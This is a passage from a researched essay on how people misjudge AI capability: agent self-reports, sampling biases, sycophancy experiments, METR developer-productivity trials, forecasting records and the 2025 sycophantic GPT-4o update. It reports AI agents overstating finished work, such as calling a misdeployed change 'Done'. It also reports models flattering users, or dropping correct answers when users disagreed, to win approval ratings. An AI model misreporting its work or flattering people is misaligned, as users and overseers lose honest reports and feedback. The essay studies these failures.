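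To see what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69 percent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though much of the work was genuine. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user never got the change they had asked for. Another reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the version before the repair. Such reports are harder to catch than an invented summary of a web page, because a developer who checks whether the tests passed will find that they did. After a challenge, resolving the problem typically took three more messages from the user and five to six minutes of recorded computer time, though some cases took far longer.

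It is therefore uncertain whether self-reports have become more reliable since the WildChat logs. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals of requests for missing abilities, while Yang and colleagues counted false claims about work, most of which the agents could do. Nobody seems to have applied the same measure to both generations of models. The most likely change is in the kind of error. Most assistants can now open links, so they have less occasion to claim falsely that they opened one, but they have more occasion to call a long job finished when part of it is missing.

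Yang and colleagues also tested whether another model, GPT-6 Astra, could find the false claims when given each report and the log of the work. It found 60 percent of them. With instructions based on the typical errors, it found 87 percent and raised fewer false alarms. Asking a model can therefore be a useful check if it has records to compare the claims with, which ChatGPT did not have when the lawyers asked it about their cases.

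## Which conversations people see

Even someone who caught every false report by an assistant would know only the conversations they had seen. Which conversations a person sees depends on what they think to ask, which version of the model answers, when they last made a serious attempt, and what other people share with them. As a result, one person can overestimate a model while another underestimates the same model.

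### Prompts, versions and dates

A person who thinks of an assistant as a better search engine will ask it for recipes and opening hours, get adequate answers, and have no reason to think more of it. In one of its Economic Index studies of how people use AI, Anthropic found that the education levels of prompts and answers are closely related. People who write simply may therefore never see how the same model answers a specialist, and so keep a low opinion of it.

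People also stop asking for help with tasks the assistant has failed at. Suppose an assistant gets 70 percent of scheduling problems right, and each user stops asking it about scheduling after the first failure. By the third try, about 66 percent of users have stopped (1 − 0.7³), and all of them have seen a success rate below 70 percent. The other 34 percent have seen three successes out of three and overestimate the assistant. But they keep using it, so they can revise their view when it fails later, while those who stopped get no further evidence.

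Companies tend to reserve their strongest models, and the longest computation per answer, for paying customers, so free users who judge "AI" by what they get will usually underestimate it. A manager who tries the best model at its highest setting and then buys a cheaper one to answer customers' emails will overestimate what the cheaper one can do. Some products choose the model automatically, so users may not know which one they are judging.

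People whose impression of language models is old usually underestimate them, since most abilities have improved. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2 percent before OpenAI's o3 model to about 41 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts it at 94 percent by September 2026. Someone who stopped asking for proofs in early 2025 now has a badly outdated impression, though someone who only wanted recipes may have missed little. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65 percent of American adults had used a language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2025. The other 35 percent include people who have never tried one and people who last tried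 one long ago. An old impression can also be too favourable, for instance if the company has since removed a tool the user relied on.

### How many r's in "strawberry"

In 2024, many people shared screenshots in which ChatGPT and other assistants wrote that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. The mistake was easy to reproduce. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than as ten letters, so it can count the r's only if it has learned from its training text how those tokens are spelled.

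The screenshots were good evidence that a capable model could fail at spelling, but much weaker evidence that such models could not do mathematics or reason. Human projection, as described by Dreyfuss and Raux, would explain why people drew the broader conclusion anyway, since an adult who can't count three letters is unlikely to be good at algebra.

The observation then went out of date. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through intermediate steps before answering and usually got the count right, and an assistant that can run a program can count letters exactly. But the underlying weakness remained. Models in the 2025 study of word puzzles still missed words as common as "data". By then "strawberry" had become a poor test, because the web was full of the correct answer and a model could get this word right and still misspell others.

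Shared examples don't show how many attempts they came from. If 10,000 people ask a question that a model gets right 99 percent of the time, about 100 of them will see a wrong answer. If only the wrong answers are funny enough to post, people who know the model only from posts will see only failures. Likewise, if a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 solutions, and people who see only those will overestimate the model.

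### What twenty successes rule out

Checking answers oneself supplies the missing denominator, but the sample is usually small. Suppose a lawyer checks an AI assistant's summaries of 20 contracts and finds no errors. If each summary independently has probability p of containing an error, the chance of 20 clean summaries is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 36 percent if p is 5 percent, 12 percent if p is 10 percent, and 5 percent if p is about 13.9 percent. At the 95 percent confidence level, a perfect record is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean summaries gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, in this case 15 percent.

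Ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent in the same way takes 59 successes in a row, and ruling out one above 1 percent takes 299. A single failure among the 20 summaries would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 14 to about 22 percent.

The best guess is lower than the upper limit. If the lawyer began by considering every failure rate equally likely, the expected failure rate after 20 successes would be 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent. For a firm with 1,000 contracts, that means about 45 faulty summaries, compared with about 139 at the upper limit. The firm might accept 45 but not 139, so 20 successes may be too few to base a decision on.

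The calculation also covers only contracts like those the lawyer tried. Twenty clean summaries of two-page leases don't show how often the assistant would fail on hundred-page merger agreements. Twenty follow-up questions in one chat also don't count as twenty independent trials, because they share the same context. If 100 firms each tried 20 contracts with an assistant that failed 14 percent of the time, about five would see no failures, and anyone who heard only from those five would badly underestimate how often it fails.

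### Questions and examples that fit the user's view

A conversation can also favour what the user already believes. The two experiments below measured political opinions and beliefs about a number rule, but not beliefs about what the model could do.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans look up a disputed topic, such as universal health care or student debt, and then write a short essay. One group used a conventional search engine, another a chatbot running on GPT-4, and a third the same chatbot with references to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The researchers subtracted the share of queries that disagreed with the person's existing opinion from the share that agreed with it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave references.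 Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so 15 points is roughly half a query per person.

The more one-sided questions did not change people's stated opinions or make their essays more one-sided. Sharma and colleagues think this may be because the neutral chatbot kept supplying balanced information. Afterwards, participants read one article that matched their opinion and one that did not. On a five-point scale, the chatbot groups' agreement with the first article was 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than with the second, compared with 0.8 points higher for the search-engine group. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion led people to ask even more one-sided questions.

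An assistant may also choose the examples a user sees. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this can mislead even a perfectly logical person. They adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Players tend to test sequences that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers rising by two", but such tests can't expose a guess that is too narrow. In Wason's original study, 6 of 29 participants found the rule on their first attempt and 21 eventually did, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026).

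In Batista and Griffiths' version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. If one in ten even sequences rises by two, the sequence 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the rule "even numbers rising by two" as under "even numbers". A player who considers the two rules equally likely at first, and thinks the chatbot picked 8-10-12 at random from sequences that fit the true rule, should become 91 percent confident in the narrower rule. A second such sequence should raise that to 99 percent. But if the chatbot picked both sequences to fit the player's guess, they are no evidence for it. A random even sequence would have refuted the narrower rule nine times out of ten.

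The general proof assumes that users name each hypothesis with probability equal to their belief in it, and that the chatbot then draws an example from the hypothesis they name. Under these assumptions, the overall probability of each example equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. Averaged over many users, belief in each hypothesis is therefore the same after the chat as before, even though each user becomes more and more certain of the hypothesis they named.

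To test this, the researchers had 557 people play three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each round, players gave a guess and rated how likely it was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
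| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses, and players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise the player but given no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8 percent found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than flattery. Players who saw fitting sequences and those who saw contradicting ones found the rule at different rates, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.143). More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the group whose guesses were confirmed.

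These results only partly apply to beliefs about the model. When a user sets a task and checks the answer against an independent source, the outcome depends on what the model can do, whatever the user believes. The sampling argument applies when the assistant supplies the evidence about itself. A manager who writes "I think you'd be good at screening job applications, show me" is asking for examples that fit the guess, much as Lemoine did when he asked LaMDA how to show off its sentience.

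Agreement can also hide errors, because a user who is wrong will count the answer as a success if the assistant agrees. Batista and Griffiths cite a study of medical and mathematical questions in which, in 14.7 percent of cases, models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after users disagreed. They also cite experiments in which sycophancy raised people's trust in models and their ratings of the replies' quality. Sharma and colleagues' finding suggests that sceptics may ask trick questions while admirers ask for impressive demonstrations, but the participants in that study did not ask about the chatbot's abilities.

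### Forecasts that were too low

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that people mostly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months. If conversations that make AI look good were the main influence on beliefs about it, most people should have expected too much.

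The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that level in April. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what it had scored by September.

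Whether forecasts of AI progress look too high or too low depends partly on which ones are scored. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks the loudest public predictions, found that one of the first five it could settle was correct. People who mostly hear the loudest predictions could therefore reasonably conclude that AI is overhyped, while people who follow expert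 panels could conclude the reverse.

Limited contact with AI can't fully explain the low forecasts, because researchers who built such systems also made low forecasts. Todd blames his own errors on faulty extrapolation, which more chatting with models would not have corrected. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that, on the scale he now thinks appropriate, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent.

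### Staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its employees when AI would match a skilled professional on eight tasks, from everyday emails to Nobel-level scientific discoveries (summarized in Korean in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the employees and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

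The researchers are right that Anthropic's employees and the public have different experiences of AI. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of the employees and 26 percent of the public said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A person who asks a chatbot a few questions a day sees nothing like this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly contrasts most people, who find AI modestly useful, with the builders and obsessive users who fear where it is heading.

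The agreement about present abilities counts against this explanation. If employees expected more simply because they had seen better results, they should also have rated today's AI more highly. But the researchers left out "don't know" answers, which may hide part of such a difference. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public gave that answer, depending on the question. People with little experience of AI may well have given it more often, and leaving them out would make the public look better informed than it is.

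Employees also differ from the public in ways unrelated to their daily use of AI. Many probably joined the company because they already expected rapid progress, and they have a financial interest in it. Todd's scoring suggests that higher expectations have lately been more accurate, but it can't show who is right about 2030.

A comparison of light and heavy users would be more informative, and the closest 2026 data come from Claude users. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) presents the first results from a survey begun in April and examines whether people's use of AI shapes their expectations. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, Anthropic called expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" across groups, regardless of experience. That counts against the idea that more use by itself makes people expect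 faster progress. But even the least experienced respondents were Claude users, so the survey can't show what people who rarely or never use AI would expect if they used it more.

Businesses seem to have learned from experience, at least about their own behaviour. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* used US Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026 to compare firms' predictions of their AI use with their actual use. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions. However, firms have some control over whether they adopt AI, so they may predict this better than they predict which tasks a model gets right, which they can't control.

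## How much faster developers feel and are

A programmer who finishes a job with an AI tool knows roughly how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without the tool. Any estimate of the time saved is therefore partly a guess, even for someone who uses the tool every day. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested such estimates by randomly choosing which tasks programmers could do with AI.

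### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

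Each developer listed tasks, preferably of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Setting the task list in advance avoids a problem with counting lines of code or finished changes, which can rise when developers write longer code or split work into smaller pieces without getting more done. On the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110, they had to work without generative AI.

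The developers timed their own work, including any corrections they made after a colleague reviewed the code. Faulty timekeeping can't explain the result, because on the tasks with screen recordings, the length of the recordings gave nearly the same answer as the developers' own figures.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI by fitting the equation log T = α + β × A + δ × log F. T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a measure of difficulty. The estimated change in time, exp(β) − 1, was an increase of 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Simply comparing average times gave an increase of 34 percent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

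| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken 80 minutes.

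The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take were still informative, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual time when AI was allowed. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast savings of a third or more, and the slowdown was larger where they had forecast smaller savings. They were therefore much better at judging how tasks compared with one another than at getting the actual numbers right.

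### Why they were slower and did not notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large and complex, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors rely on. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. The fifth cause was their optimism about AI. Using it was optional, so developers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. The trial was too small to show how much each cause contributed.

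The 44 percent of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, which counts against the common objection that the developers were too inexperienced with the tools. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did seem to work faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours of experience before the study, and adding their tasks reduced the apparent gain for this more experienced group from about 25 percent to roughly zero.

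Why the developers didn't notice is less certain. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reading output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said the work took less effort. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted work may feel easy partly because people are less mentally engaged, not because they are more efficient. After the study, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. That may have been sensible even though their time estimates were wrong, because easier work can be worth some extra time.

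The survey question may also have contributed to the error. The exit survey asked for a single number covering all the tasks, and the exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on a job with an unfamiliar tool, and an episode like that is probably easier to remember than several small delays. However, the forecasts before the study covered one task at a time and were about as far off, so the survey question can't be the whole explanation.

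The trial also cannot show that chat caused developers to misjudge their speed. On tasks where AI was allowed, they used Cursor's agent, which can edit files and run commands, 55 percent of the time and its chat 48 percent of the time. They also had automatic code completion on most of these tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to allow all of these tools or none of them. The developers also had much more to go on than a model's replies. They ran the code, repaired it and usually had a colleague review it, so they could learn whether it worked but not whether they had saved time.

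### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that by the following February METR no longer trusted the trial's design. The data covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI allowed, returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new developers took an estimated 4 percent less (interval: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone, AI might have made no difference to either group.

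METR believes the real savings were larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most tended to be missing from the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the other 60. AI then reduces the total from 200 hours to 160, a saving of 20 percent. But the developer dreads doing the 40 tasks by hand, so submits only 20 of them, along with the other 60. Those 80 tasks would take 160 hours without AI and 140 with it, so even a perfectly run trial would find a saving of only 12.5 percent.

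Now suppose there are four such developers, and a fifth with the same amount of work who saves half the time on every task and therefore refuses to take part. The average saving across all five is 26 percent, but the saving measured in the trial is still 12.5 percent.

A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks for this reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those. If developers mostly abandoned long tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it is. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Developers who did other work while an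 agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

This argument depends only on developers being able to tell where AI will help more, and the first trial showed that they could. The people who refused may still have overestimated how much AI would save them, since the same trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) also found that developers could tell where AI would help more. In the follow-up data, AI saved about 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast substantial savings, and an estimated 25 percent for the developer who gained most. A rough correction for the missing tasks and people, using deliberately generous assumptions, raised the overall saving to about 20 percent. The direction of the bias is therefore well supported, but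 its size remains uncertain.

The slowdown of early 2025 is thus a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed now, especially since models have improved greatly since the follow-up. But developers' own estimates may still be wrong, because a better tool can speed up their work without making them better at judging by how much.

### Seconds saved with a chatbot

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied time savings from chat alone in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Their three preregistered studies, with 2,691 American participants in total, used small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do them alone or with the chatbot.

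| | Average prediction | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted quite accurately how long the tasks would take without help, but tasks with the chatbot took twice as long as they expected. Even the small measured saving could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On the easier half of the tasks, people with the chatbot were 10 seconds slower. On average they spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 on the reply, so a more capable model could have saved them little time. The optimism was specific to AI, since participants expected to save only about 11 seconds with help from another person described as highly intelligent.

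The chatbot did reduce mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 people had predicted. As with the developers, work with AI can feel easier without being much quicker.

The third study tested whether experience corrects the error. Participants who had just done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5 percent of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had done the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yet on these later tasks, people who used the chatbot took about 7 seconds longer. Two tasks is little experience, but it moved people's beliefs in the wrong direction.

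These results apply only to tasks that take a few minutes, and they mostly concern predictions rather than memories of finished work. In the second study, people in the AI group also had to send the chatbot at least one message, even for questions as easy as which colour white and black make. In real life, many would have answered without it. But when participants in the first study had the choice, they used the chatbot for 38 percent of the easy tasks, while people asked in advance had said they would use it for only 20 percent.

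People can also underestimate the benefit. In an early experiment, developers built a simple web server about 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. According to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), they thought they had gained less. This result and METR's would both make sense if people tend to report a moderate gain whatever the actual effect, which is too low when AI helps a lot and too high when it slows them down. Two experiments are not enough to establish this tendency.

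In the wider literature, when developers misjudge how much coding assistants help them, they usually seem to overestimate it. Wittig (2026, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*) reviewed studies of the assistants' effect on productivity and found that the benefits look stronger when researchers ask for perceptions than when they use objective measures. But the studies used 187 different indicators in total, and typically only five each, so part of this difference may come from measuring different things.

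### Speed and value

Even a correct estimate of the time AI saves can exaggerate its value, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who completes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, and the engineer completes four documents and eight pull requests in the same day.

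The old list of work would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33 percent. The new list takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, which makes the gain look like 50 percent. The gain in value lies between the two. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, or by 41 percent. The three figures differ much more when AI saves more time. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gain is 67 percent on the old list, 200 percent on the new list and 124 percent in value.

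This order holds only if people know where AI saves them time and divide their day accordingly. The first trial makes that doubtful, and METR notes that misjudging where AI saves time could reverse the order.

"Cadillac task" is METR's term for work that somebody does only because AI has made it easy. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) collected 44 descriptions of work that respondents had done in the past month only because a coding agent existed. Prototypes and experiments made up 23 percent of them and internal tools 20 percent, and only one respondent said that the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. For the other 43, the true answer to "How long would this have taken without AI?" might be three weeks, but nobody would have spent three weeks on it. The work can still be useful, for instance if a quick prototype shows that an idea is not worth pursuing.

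To measure speed and value separately, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, managers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. For one question, respondents estimated how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

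A small amount of new work can greatly inflate an estimate of speed. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and works as before for the rest of the week. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the academic can claim to be almost four times as fast, even if the website hardly matters. METR was surprised that the survey showed no wider a gap between speed and value.

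The value figures are still only people's opinions of their own work. Only about 2 percent of those METR contacted by email responded, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers but didn't. The median respondent also thought, in retrospect, that AI was already raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first trial was running then, and its developers believed they were faster with AI when they were slower. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate could be right, but the trial gives reason to doubt it.

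METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible reasons. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or too cautious. Their work may differ from other people's, or they may have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI is especially valuable. METR slightly favors the first explanation. The survey can't show which is right, because nobody measured the true value of anyone's work.

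METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. It recommends that surveys prioritize managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work, and ask about value instead of speed. This advice also applies to the staff surveys some AI companies use in safety decisions.

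### What finished work can show

Company records can track developers' output without relying on how fast they feel. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that Microsoft developers merged more pull requests after adopting command-line coding agents, and that the increase lasted.

But writing code is only one step in making software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but software output did not rise as much. With agents, reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A developer who finishes a change in half the usual time may therefore be right about having worked faster, but not see the extra time a colleague spends checking it. The study was not a randomized trial,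 so other differences between the firms could have affected the results.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion. In the first trial, developers wrote 47 percent more code with AI for the same amount of forecast work, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also took longer to finish the work.

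METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), avoids making anyone work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not hold back tasks, because there was only one. But the pilot compares two models on one task, so it can't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

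## Chat impressions in release decisions

Companies also use impressions from chat to decide whether a model is ready for release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, felt wrong, but users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company sided with the users, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days later.

### The GPT-4o update

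OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on example responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

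In the usual review that followed, the combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other people's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with employees, that users preferred the answers from this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

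The doubts came from what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend a lot of time chatting with a new model. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The sources disagree about how specific this warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a specific problem it could check for.

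OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few subjective objections were enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update on April 24 and 25.

Users soon complained about the flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

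The previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back to an even earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why approval rewards flattery

A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, but not why. Someone who shares a business plan may approve of a reply because it found a mistake or because it called the plan brilliant, and the reward is the same. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that exploit quirks in the people rating them "to look preferable" without giving better answers. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes agreeable replies more common if they get more approval on average.

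Several changes that each look harmless can add up, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user's plan has a serious flaw, and the model can either point it out or praise the plan. The main reward signal gives the correction 0.8 and the praise 0.5, while the user-feedback signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of 20 percent, the correction earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the praise 0.58. Raising the weight to 30 percent leaves the correction ahead, 0.68 to 0.62. But two such changes together raise it to 40 percent, and praise scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen the model still choosing the correction.

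OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A user can enjoy a week of compliments and still be worse off for believing them. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

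### What the testers' success proves

A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem. For a win rate near 50 percent, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.09. But if flattery adds five points to the win rate, the larger test only measures the inflated rate more precisely. The trial users were right about what they liked, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their liking as evidence that the model was good for them.

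Ordinary users also helped expose the fault. Once the update was public, they could describe what bothered them and share examples, while the A/B test mostly recorded clicks and visits. So how OpenAI collected users' impressions mattered, as well as which users they came from.

The testers were right in this one case, but nobody outside the company knows how often they object to updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80 percent of the bad ones and 20 percent of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 18 good ones, so only 31 percent of their objections would be justified. An update they objected to would still be about three times as likely to be bad as the average update, which is enough reason to spend a few days looking for the cause, but not to cancel the update without further tests. The March version had also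 reached the public, so hands-on testing had either missed its sycophancy or failed to stop it.

### A ranking made from votes

Developers can also get impressions from the public before a launch. Visitors to the website Arena (launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena until January 2026) type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank models, and companies advertise high rankings.

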